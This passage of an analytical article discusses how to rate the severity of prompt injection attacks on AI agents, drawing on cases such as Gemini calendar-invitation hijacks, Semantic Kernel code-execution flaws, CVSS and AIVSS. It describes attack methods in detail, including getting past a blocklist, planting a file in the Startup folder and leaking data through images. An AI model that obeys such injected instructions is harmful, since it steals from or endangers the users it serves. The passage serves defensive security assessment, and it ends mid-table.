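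Judged by its harm alone, SearchLeak deserves a critical rating. An outsider could choose what to search for, receive the results and perhaps use them to take over accounts. The victim only had to click a link to a site they had good reason to trust. Someone who reports a similar one-click theft to Microsoft can now cite SearchLeak as a precedent, but can't rely on the published table to predict the rating.

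## When do harmful or irreversible actions make an injection critical?

Once an attacker has read a stolen file, nobody can take it back, but an agent's other actions vary in how easily they can be undone. A user can restore an archived email with one click but may never recover a payment to a stranger. An injection that triggers an action deserves a critical rating when the harm is serious and the victim can't undo it, even if the attacker controlled only a single call. CVSS scores reflect, within limits, how serious the harm is, but not whether the victim can undo it.

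### What it takes to undo an action

| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible by the user | A few minutes with the product's own controls | Archiving an email, moving a meeting, switching on a light |
| Reversible at a cost | Money, expert work or someone else's help | Deleting files that last night's backup still holds, making a card payment that the bank agrees to refund |
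| Irreversible | Nothing the victim does restores what they had | Paying in cryptocurrency, deleting the only copy of a file, publishing a secret, unlocking a door for a burglar |

A rater should classify the consequence as well as the action, because undoing the action may not undo the consequence. Locking the door again takes a second, but it doesn't bring back what the burglar took. Similarly, a company can delete a post that contains a password, but anyone who copied the password still has it.

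The same tool can belong to all three classes. If an agent deletes a contract, the user may find it in the trash folder, an administrator may have to restore it from a backup, or there may be no other copy. An action can also change class over time, so an injection that hides its effects is worse than one that does the same thing openly. Suppose the mail assistant deletes a message on an attacker's orders and leaves this out of its summary. If the provider empties the trash after 30 days, a user who notices on day 31 has lost the message permanently.

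One irreversible call can do more harm than broad control over reversible ones. If an attacker gains full control of an assistant that only labels, archives and sorts mail, the user could undo the changes in an afternoon. An attacker who can trigger only one call in a bookkeeping agent does far more damage if that call pays a $30,000 invoice to the attacker's account. The cryptocurrency transfer by the agent Freysa was a real case of this kind.

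A rater has to consider the size of the loss as well as whether it is permanent, because irreversibility alone doesn't make an injection critical. An unwanted email usually can't be unsent, but it usually does little harm. Reversible actions can also add up. Moving 100,000 files to the wrong folder could stop a company from working for days, even though moving one is only a nuisance.

### Rating the calendar attacks on Gemini

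In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used a rating method that takes reversibility into account. They used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini assistants through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. In a typical attack, the title of an invitation contained malicious instructions, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events.

Gemini consisted of a central model and several specialised agents, and only the central model could start another agent. The calendar agent therefore couldn't open a window itself. But the central model received the calendar agent's output, which included the planted instructions. These told the central model to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then call the home-control tool. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, the window opened.

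The researchers adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each attack's impact on the user in four ways, from negligible to critical, and kept the highest of the four:

- **Financial:** a loss of more than $10,000 is critical.
- **Operational:** the rating depends on how hard the action is to reverse. It is minor if reversal is easy, moderate if it takes some effort, severe if it takes significant effort, and critical if the user loses a capability altogether, for example through an account takeover.
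- **Safety:** a threat to the user's life is critical.
- **Privacy:** the theft of emails or passwords is critical, as is live recording of the user.

They then rated likelihood by averaging six scores between 0 and 3, for the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the user has to do. An attack triggered by a routine question scores 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 2.5, which counts as "very likely". Every attack got this label except phishing, where the victim also has to enter their details. The final ratings therefore differ almost entirely because of impact.

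| Risk | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching on the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues rate ten of the 14 threats high or above, which is 71%, although they give the figure as 73%. They didn't test all 14. The disinformation case comes from another researcher's earlier attack, and they inferred that the worm would work from their success in stealing emails. The likelihood scores also leave out how often Gemini obeyed the instructions, so "very likely" means the attack is easy to attempt.

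An injection that opens the user's windows is rated critical even though its operational impact is minor, since the user can close them. The researchers rated the safety impact severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact critical because someone could photograph the user at home. Similarly, when an injection streams video to the attacker, the user can quickly end the call but can't erase what the attacker has already seen. The method keeps the highest of the four ratings, so a permanent loss in one respect still determines the overall rating when the other effects are easy to reverse.

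The rating for deleted calendar events is less convincing. Nassi and colleagues considered the impact minor because the user can reschedule a meeting, but their attack deleted an event at random. The user would first have to work out which one was missing, and it might have been a hospital appointment. The financial scale's weakness is that it considers only the size of a loss. A $500 payment gets the same rating whether or not the bank can recover it.

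### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its reply, which they printed in full, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Google also said that it had given the work higher priority. It required users to confirm more of Gemini's sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. It then tested these defences against the original prompts and many variations.

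The researchers also recalculated the risk with their own recommended defences in place, including confirmations and stricter separation between agents. They assumed an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, expert knowledge and months of preparation. The average likelihood score fell from 2.5 to 1.17, which made the attacks "unlikely" and left no threat above medium. The cutoff for "unlikely" is 1.2, so if just one of the six scores in that average were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and all six threats that had been critical or very high would be rated high.

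These defences make an attack less likely but don't reduce the harm a successful one does. Nassi and colleagues also recommended a button that lets users undo whatever the assistant has done, but left it out of the calculation because it doesn't prevent attacks. It would still reduce the harm from some attacks, since a user could quickly restore a deleted meeting, but it couldn't undo the theft of an email.

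In January 2026, the security company Miggo used another calendar invitation to manipulate Gemini. The attack exposed private meeting data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Android Authority reported that it worked despite the changes Google made after the earlier study, and that Google has since added more protections.

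### Recovery and injury in CVSS

CVSS 4.0 has a supplemental metric called Recovery, with the values automatic, user and irrecoverable. FIRST specifies that supplemental metrics don't affect the score, so a vendor can rate a flaw irrecoverable without changing its score.

Recovery wouldn't capture most irreversible actions even if it counted, because it describes how a system's services regain performance and availability after an attack. A payment agent that has sent $30,000 to a thief is still running normally, so by this definition there is nothing to recover.

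The metrics that affect the score can't easily make up for this. Suppose an injection makes the mail assistant delete every message in the mailbox, without any user interaction. If the rater treats the assistant and mailbox as one system and records a high integrity loss, the score is 7.5 in version 3.1 and 8.7 in version 4.0. If the rater also decides that the mailbox has become unavailable, the scores rise to 9.1 and 8.8. With the same metric values, the scores are the same whether or not a copy of the mail exists. A customer with good backups may lower its own score afterwards, but the vendor's published score doesn't show which customers could recover.

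Under CVSS, a rater can record an unauthorised payment as a high integrity loss if it has a "direct, serious consequence". This lets the rater distinguish a trivial transfer from a ruinous one, but CVSS sets no dollar threshold.

CVSS 4.0 covers harm to people in two places. The vendor can fill in a supplemental metric called Safety, and an organisation that uses the product can record a safety impact when it adjusts the score for its own circumstances. Only the organisation's entry affects the score. Both use the injury categories of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The organisation can record a safety impact if the flaw could predictably cause a major injury to at least one person.

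Suppose a care home uses an assistant that can open the front door, and some residents would be in danger if they wandered into traffic. An email makes the assistant unlock the door. If the lock is a separate system with a high integrity loss, and the assistant's own integrity loss is low, the base score is 7.7. The care home can replace the lock's integrity value with "safety", which raises the score to 8.9, still rated high. If it also does this for the lock's availability, the score is 9.1, which is critical. FIRST's wording doesn't make clear whether a customer should change one value or both.

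In an ordinary house, the score would probably stay at 7.7. A burglary is a foreseeable result of an unlocked door, but a major injury is much less foreseeable, and CVSS doesn't cover threats to property. Customers also have to make the adjustment themselves, and few households will calculate a CVSS score.

### Fixed risk scores for tools

Another approach is to decide in advance how dangerous each tool is. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a defence that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It gives every tool a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or financially significant.

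| Action | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Read a file, search the web | 0.1 |
| Send a direct message | 0.3 |
| Send an email | 0.5 |
| Delete an email | 0.6 |
| Share a file | 0.7 |
| Reserve a hotel | 0.8 |
| Delete a file, change a password | 0.9 |
| Send money | 1.0 |

SIEVE first compares each call with a plan it made from the user's request. If the call clearly matches, it runs without any use of the risk score. Otherwise, SIEVE calculates how well the call fits the user's task:

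Alignment = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × trust in the source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

SIEVE approves a call if its total is 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between. The risk score can change the total by no more than 0.1. If the other three ratings are all 0.85, SIEVE approves reading a file, with a total of 0.855, but asks before sending money, with a total of 0.765. If they are all 0.9, it approves sending the money without asking.

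In one failure that Liang and colleagues analysed, a user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event. An attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. SIEVE approved the call to share the file, despite the tool's risk score of 0.7, because the call looked necessary for the user's task.

The scores are a sensible rough guide for deciding when to be careful, but they would make a poor severity scale. They depend only on the tool, not on what the agent does with it. Deleting a duplicate gets the same 0.9 as deleting the only copy of a contract, and a $1 payment gets the same 1.0 as a $100,000 one. The order is also debatable, since a hotel reservation, which the user can often cancel, scores higher than an email, which could permanently disclose a trade secret. Liang and colleagues set the scores by judgement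 and didn't compare them with records of actual losses.

A tool can also be much more dangerous than its name suggests. SIEVE gives a risk score of 0.1 to a tool that lists a city's hotels, but in May, Microsoft (2026) described how a hotel search tool of its own let an attacker run programs on the host.

### Code execution through Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, passes the model's tool calls to ordinary code. Microsoft's researchers found two flaws in how it did so.

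The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in the Python version. The researchers built an agent that searched a list of hotels by city. When the model called the search tool, the framework inserted the city name into a line of code and ran that line to filter the list. An attacker could therefore put commands in the city name. The developers had blocked a list of terms to prevent this, but the researchers found a way around it. They used a single prompt to launch the calculator program on the computer running the agent.

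The second, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET version. A plugin let agents run code in a cloud sandbox, and a helper function copied files from the sandbox to the host. The developers had accidentally made this function available to the model as a tool, with no limits on where it could save a file. An attacker could have the agent write a malicious program in the sandbox and copy it to the host's Windows Startup folder. The program would run the next time a user signed in, giving the attacker control of the host.

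Launching a calculator is easy to reverse, but the flaw is serious because the attacker could have run another command instead, such as one that deletes files or copies passwords. Here a rater has to consider everything the same access allows, not just the demonstrated harm. The victim can reverse part of the damage by rebuilding the host and replacing its passwords, but can't make copied data secret again. Microsoft warns that installing the update doesn't show whether someone exploited the flaw earlier, and advises customers who find suspicious activity from that period to investigate what the host could reach.

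### Does the critical score belong to the injection or the framework?

Both flaws have scores close to the maximum. Action1's *CVE-2026-25592* lists that flaw at 9.9. MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), lists the hotel search flaw at 10.0, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists it at 9.9. The lower score assumes that the attacker needs low privileges.

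These scores are for the flaws in the framework. MITRE's record classifies the hotel search flaw as code injection, an old category of software error, and CERT.hr's description names the faulty filter without mentioning prompts. According to Microsoft, exploiting the flaw requires a way to inject a prompt and an agent that uses the vulnerable search feature in its default configuration. Microsoft also says that the model worked as designed when it turned text into a tool call, and that the fault lay in the code that trusted the result.

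The fixes support this view. Microsoft replaced the search filter's blocklist with a short list of permitted operations, added other checks, and removed the file-copying function from the model's tools. None of these changes makes the model better at resisting an injection. An attacker may still be able to make an updated hotel agent search for the wrong city, but the search no longer runs the attacker's commands.

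Still, the score depends on an injection, because an attacker who can't influence the model's tool calls can't reach the flaw through the agent. CVSS assumes such conditions are met. When an attack requires a particular configuration, FIRST tells raters to score the system as if it had that configuration. A 9.9 therefore shows how severe the flaw is once the attacker can influence the agent's input, but not how easily an injection succeeds against a particular model.

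Someone who reports an injection into a product that uses the old framework can fairly call the whole attack critical, since it gives the attacker control of the host. Once the vendor has installed the update, the same injection needs a new rating based on what it can still do. If the agent can only search for hotels, that may be almost nothing. If it can also book rooms that the user can't cancel, the attacker can still spend the user's money, and the framework's score doesn't measure how serious that would be.

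## How should permissions count when they limit the attacker?

The same hostile email can deserve any rating from low to critical, depending on what the agent that obeys it can do. The rating should be based on the agent's effective permissions, meaning what an attacker can achieve through it in practice, including by combining tools. These are often wider than the permissions in its settings.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, offers three measures. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls apply. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before it needs another independent decision. A mail assistant that can read every file but only write drafts has a wide reachable surface, but its maximum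 completed effect is a draft.

### One email, four versions of the assistant

Suppose four companies run the same mail assistant, and an email lets an attacker freely choose the assistant's tool calls, so it is fully compromised. All four versions can read the user's inbox and search the user's files, but each company has granted different additional permissions. The fourth version's include a shell, a tool that runs commands on the machine.

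| Version | The most an attacker can complete without further help from the user | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, with no way to send data out | A false answer | Low |
| Can write drafts but not send them | A false answer, or a draft in the user's mailbox | Medium |
| Can send once the user approves | The same, plus a request to send anything to anyone | High |
| Unattended, with sending and a shell | Theft of all mail and files, messages in the user's name, commands on the host | Critical |

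In the read-only version, the attacker can make the assistant search for anything, but the results go only to the user, who could already see them. The attacker can still falsify the answer, which could be costly if the answer gives new bank details for a supplier. The rating should therefore rise to medium if staff pay invoices using the assistant's answers without checking them.

The low rating is justified only if the attacker has no way to get data out. If the assistant's replies can load external images, the attacker can search the whole mailbox and receive the results, and the rating rises to critical. A settings page that shows no "send" permission is therefore poor evidence for a low rating. Better evidence would be a test of every route data might leave by, including images, links, web requests and any log or shared document that an outsider can open.

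An attacker can also extract data through drafts, but the user has to send them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to the hostile email. The draft is already addressed to the attacker, who can have the assistant add private information to it. That information leaks if the user sends the draft without reading it carefully. This requires a particular request and a careless user, so a medium rating seems fair. The rating should rise to high if most users send drafts unchanged, and to critical if outsiders can open the drafts folder or a rule sends drafts automatically. It could fall to low if the assistant can't access other mail or files while it writes a reply.

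Approval prompts give the attacker more control over timing than drafts do. A draft waits until the user decides to send something, but a hijacked assistant can ask for approval at a busy moment and ask again after a refusal. The user still has to approve each message, which makes it harder to empty the mailbox quietly over several weeks. The high rating assumes that the surrounding program shows the user each message's real recipient and full contents. If the model writes the description instead, the attacker can dictate it, and the rating should be critical. A realistic test in which users refused nearly all such requests would support a medium rating.

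In the unattended version, where nobody checks what the agent does, a single restriction wouldn't bring the rating below critical. If the company sandboxes the shell, the attacker can still email every file to an outside address. If it limits email to colleagues instead, the attacker can send the files out through the shell, provided the shell has network access. With both restrictions and no network access from the sandbox, a rating of high would be reasonable, because the attacker could still email the whole company as the user.

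### Why listed permissions mislead

Companies usually approve tools one at a time, but an attacker can combine them. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One of its examples is a tool that reads files, followed by one that sends email. Each operation looks legitimate, and only the flow of data between them reveals the theft. An attacker can also combine information. A director's travel dates, a law firm's name and a meeting title may each be harmless, but together they could reveal a planned acquisition.

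Installing a single MCP server, a program that supplies tools to an agent, can give the agent a dangerous combination of tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) tested ten chains of three tools, in which one reads outside content, another reaches private data and the last sends that data out. Nine of the chains combined tools at random from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from the same server.

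Tool names can also mislead, because they don't always show what a tool can do. Willison explained that a tool for "reading" web pages can send data out in the addresses it requests. Such a tool may also reach places that an outsider can't. When Unit 42 attacked its own investment assistant, the tool for reading financial news could access a private server on the internal network, because nobody had restricted where it could connect. The tool for drawing charts ran code that could read any credential files left in a folder shared with the host.

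Many agents work through the user's account and can open everything the user can. Over the years, an employee may gain access to old project folders and a payroll spreadsheet that somebody shared too widely. The employee may never look at them, but an attacker can have the agent search for them in seconds. The agent may even have more access than its user. NVIDIA's AI Red Team commonly finds assistants that retrieve documents with a token that can read too much. It also finds assistants that rely on outdated copies of permissions, which leave a document exposed after its owner has restricted it.

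An agent may also have permission to use a tool without having authority to do everything the tool allows. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. An attacker could request the same renewal. The severity rating should therefore cover everything the tools will carry out, including actions the company never meant to allow.

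Finally, permissions change after the rating. OpenAI warns that a connector that is read-only today may gain write access after an update. Users also loosen the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

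Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for new sessions on most plans. The check suspends the broadest rules while it runs, but they apply again if the user switches to another mode. A rating that relies on approval prompts should include the settings and the date, because the settings may soon change.

### What sandboxes, allowlists and approval prompts remove

Nagaraja and Bahsi distinguish controls that make a system harder to reach, those that make it harder to exploit once reached, and those that limit the damage. Only the third kind changes how much a successful attack harms the victim.

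| Control | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Control of the host and access to neighbouring systems | Everything the agent can do with tools outside the sandbox, and any data or credentials inside it |
| Allowlist of destinations | Sending data directly to an address the attacker chooses | Leaks through approved services, and harm done within them |
| Allowlist of tools or commands | Any action that isn't on the list | Everything a listed tool can be made to do |
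| Approval prompt | Actions the user never sees | Whatever the agent has already read, and whatever the user approves |

A sandbox around the mail assistant's shell protects the host but does not prevent mail theft, because the mail tool has to work outside the sandbox. Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but notes that each new capability needs configuring. Each exception made to get work done widens the agent's effective permissions, so the rating should be based on the sandbox as configured.

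How much an allowlist limits an attacker depends on its entries. Allowing email only to three named colleagues removes nearly every route to an outsider, but allowing a large cloud provider's whole domain removes much less, because an attacker may be able to receive data through one of the provider's services. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. An allowlist of commands also does little if it includes a programming language that can do anything the blocked commands could.

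Approval prompts are harder to assess because their effect depends on the person reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably routine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but a controlled experiment is more concerning. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

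Those testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. A stranger's email address may also be easier to recognise as suspicious than a shell command. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with its automated check. But even if real users were four times as likely to refuse, they would still approve nearly half of the dangerous requests, so an approval prompt lowers the mail assistant's rating by at most one band.

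Fewer, more substantial approval prompts might work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but not that they spot attacks, since they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injections, and it made 720 attempts to hijack agents running Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. None succeeded while the check was on. But even with the check off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models.

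Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and would rather run agents that have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. His preference makes sense for a severity rating, because a check that usually recognises a malicious call makes theft less likely, but a hijacked agent can't expose a payroll file it has no access to.

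All of these limits have failed at times because of configuration mistakes, software flaws or people approving the wrong thing. Unit 42 concludes that no single one is sufficient. A limit should lower the rating only if someone has tested that it holds when the model follows the attacker's instructions. OpenAI recommends the same kind of test, where the tester traces a malicious request to the affected system and confirms that the limit stops it there.

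### The product's worst case or the deployment tested

Raters disagree about which configuration of the assistant should determine the published severity. Some rate the product at its reasonable worst case, because the vendor can't know how every customer has set it up. Others rate what an attacker could do in the tested deployment.

A similar question arose in a February 2026 dispute over Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. LayerX, a security company, found that a malicious calendar event could lead the assistant to run code on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10. Anthropic declined to fix it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company said the flaw was outside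 its threat model because users choose which tool servers to run and explicitly grant them permissions.

LayerX's score fits a user who has connected both a calendar and a tool that can run code on the computer, but a user who has connected only the calendar faces much less danger. Anthropic's reply is mainly about who is responsible, but the harm to a user with both tools is the same whoever chose the settings. The user may also have agreed to each tool without realising that a stranger's calendar invitation could direct the tool that runs code.

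The best reason to publish the worst case is that the most exposed customers need the warning. Customers with unrestricted assistants may never read an advisory labelled "low", while those with restricted assistants can read a worst-case advisory and lower the rating for themselves. A worst-case rating also covers customers who change their settings later. But if a vendor always assumes every tool is available, almost any injection that lets the attacker choose tool calls freely becomes critical, and customers can no longer use the rating to decide which flaws to fix first.

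FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* limits this problem by emphasising the word "reasonable". A reasonable worst case is a plausible, high-impact scenario that reflects how customers typically deploy the product. If hardly any customers give the mail assistant a shell, the vendor has good reason to score the hostile email without assuming one. But FIRST also has raters assume any configuration that an attack requires, so they should score a flaw in the shell tool itself with the shell switched on, however few customers use it.

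The dispute mostly disappears when a company builds an agent only for its own use, because there is only one deployment to rate. It matters most for products that customers can connect to tools they choose, because the vendor may not know which tools exist.

### Recording both ratings in CVSS

CVSS allows both answers. Alongside the vendor's base score, a customer can calculate an environmental score by replacing any base value with one that fits its own setup. FIRST gives the example of a service that normally runs with administrator privileges, so a compromise causes high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A customer that runs it with reduced privileges might change each loss to low.

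Suppose the vendor sells the mail assistant with unattended sending and a shell as the usual setup. Treated as one system, with high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the flaw has a version 3.1 base score of 9.8, which is critical. One customer has removed the shell and requires approval for every outgoing message. It changes user interaction to "required" and the availability loss to "none", and keeps the other values:

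- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.806
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.806 = 5.177
- Environmental score = 2.835 + 5.177 = 8.012, which rounds up to 8.1

The customer can therefore record 9.8 (critical) for the product and 8.1 (high) for its own deployment. If an employee then clicks "don't ask again", the user interaction metric goes back to "none" and the environmental score rises to 9.1 (critical).

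Customers can also adjust the score to reflect how much a loss would matter to them. If this customer is a law firm that would suffer catastrophic harm from a leak, it can set its confidentiality requirement to high. This multiplies the weight of the confidentiality loss by 1.5, up to a cap on the combined loss, and raises the score from 8.1 to 8.8.

CVSS is less helpful for the two most restricted versions. If the rater counts a false answer from the read-only assistant as a low integrity loss, the environmental score is 5.3, which is medium. Setting the customer's integrity requirement to low halves the weight of that loss, but the score falls only to 4.6, which is still medium. If the rater doesn't count a false answer as an integrity loss, the score is 0. The low rating given to this assistant above is therefore a judgement, since the formula doesn't produce it. The version that writes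 drafts scores 5.4 if the rater records low losses of confidentiality and integrity and records that the user must send the draft.

FIRST recommends validating controls before using them to lower a score, but doesn't specify how much each control should lower it, so it is easy to lower a score too far. In one of the guide's examples, a series of restrictions reduces a score from 9.3 to 1.0. This is reasonable if each restriction works independently, but an agent's safeguards may fail together. If the same model decides whether an email is malicious, whether to call a tool and how to describe the call to the user, one successful injection could defeat all three safeguards, so the customer should count them as one. AIVSS, a scoring system for agents from the security organisation OWASP, also accounts for safeguards, through a mitigation factor.

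Few people outside the customer's organisation will see its environmental score. Someone reporting an injection can help by stating which permissions the test used and which part of the harm each one allowed. The vendor can then rate the usual setup, and customers can see how much their own differs.

### Limiting the impact by design

A vendor can also limit the damage before anyone finds an injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to give an agent no more than two of these three properties in one session:

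- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through another reliable form of validation. The rule is meant to apply until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse injections.

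In Meta's main example, an attacker sends spam to try to turn an email assistant against its user. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by giving it no sensitive data, as in a test environment. To restrict C, the developer can let the assistant send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the contents. Each option blocks data theft at a different point and makes the assistant less useful in a different way.

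Only the unattended version of the mail assistant clearly breaks this rule. The other three appear to comply, yet their ratings range from low to high. Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. This is convincing when a program enforces the missing property, but less so for approval prompts, because a person may approve the theft. Meta acknowledges this weakness, giving the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

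An agent may also change its combination of properties during a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently disable outside communication before it opens internal systems. Malicious instructions from the web may still be in its prompt at that point, so this is safe only if outside communication stays off for the rest of the session. A check made only at the start would miss an agent that later regained the ability to communicate outside.

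The rule covers more than Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed the rule's inclusion of state changes, since an injected agent can do serious damage without leaking anything. He later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrustworthy content and can change things may do harm even without private data. He repeated this objection in an online discussion of the piece. For example, a mail assistant that can't read the user's mailbox but can send messages from the user's address could still be used to defraud the user's customers. Meta could reply that the sending account is a sensitive system, but by that standard most agents that can do anything important would also have B.

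A severity rating should depend on whether the vendor enforces the limit for everyone or only offers it as an option. If the mail assistant's code prevents every customer's copy from emailing outsiders, the vendor can leave theft by email to outsiders out of the base score. If administrators have to turn the restriction on, the base score should still include that theft unless most customers have done so. Only customers who have turned it on can record a lower environmental score.

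## Does a scoring system made for agents do better?

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a CVSS score according to what the agent can do. It accounts for features that CVSS has no metrics for, such as whether the agent acts without approval or remembers earlier sessions. But it raises the scores of minor flaws so much that it is worse than CVSS at separating critical flaws from high-severity ones.

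Version 0.8 of AIVSS came out on March 19, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). It was still the latest version in July, when David Westcott of the security company Spektion reviewed it in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026).

### The formula and its ten factors

The rater starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column shows plausible values for the mail assistant, assuming it sends mail without approval and keeps no memory between sessions.

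| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud services | 0.5 |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive its planning and tool use | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
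| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
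| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

The factors add up to 5.0 for the mail assistant, out of a possible 10. The rater then calculates an uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the final score:

- AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place

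The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97 because injections are often plain language that anyone can reuse, and AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones, with a default of 1.00. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

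In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives a public-facing agent malicious instructions, and the agent uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, which raises the score to 9.9.

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack takes skill and does little harm. The factor sum is 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the final score to 7.1. That is a high score, and most of it comes from the agent's features.

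### Reasons for raising the score

OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier" for ordinary flaws. An agent can combine several flaws by itself in pursuit of a goal. It also turns text into actions, so a flaw in one system can affect others. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

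Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* similarly argues that a score should reflect the cascading risks of autonomous behaviour as well as a bug's theoretical severity. Lakera sells AI security products, and OWASP lists one of its staff among the project's founding members.

The database example is less convincing than it looks, because a CVSS rater would already record a greater loss of confidentiality for an agent that can send the data out than for a tool that can't. OWASP tells raters to include every system the agent can reach through its tools in the CVSS score. In the tool misuse example, the formula counts the agent's internal development tools twice, because access to them raises the CVSS score and also gets full marks as a factor.

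The case for AIVSS is stronger for features that CVSS barely covers, such as memory that lets an attacker keep control. But the AIVSS formula gives these features little weight when the flaw is already severe. For example, the theft through the mail assistant scores 8.4 in CVSS 4.0 and 9.2 in AIVSS if the rater treats the user's request for a summary as passive interaction. Giving the assistant long-term memory would add less than 0.1 to the AIVSS score.

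### Seven critical ratings out of ten

OWASP scores one example for each of its ten core risks, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
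| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
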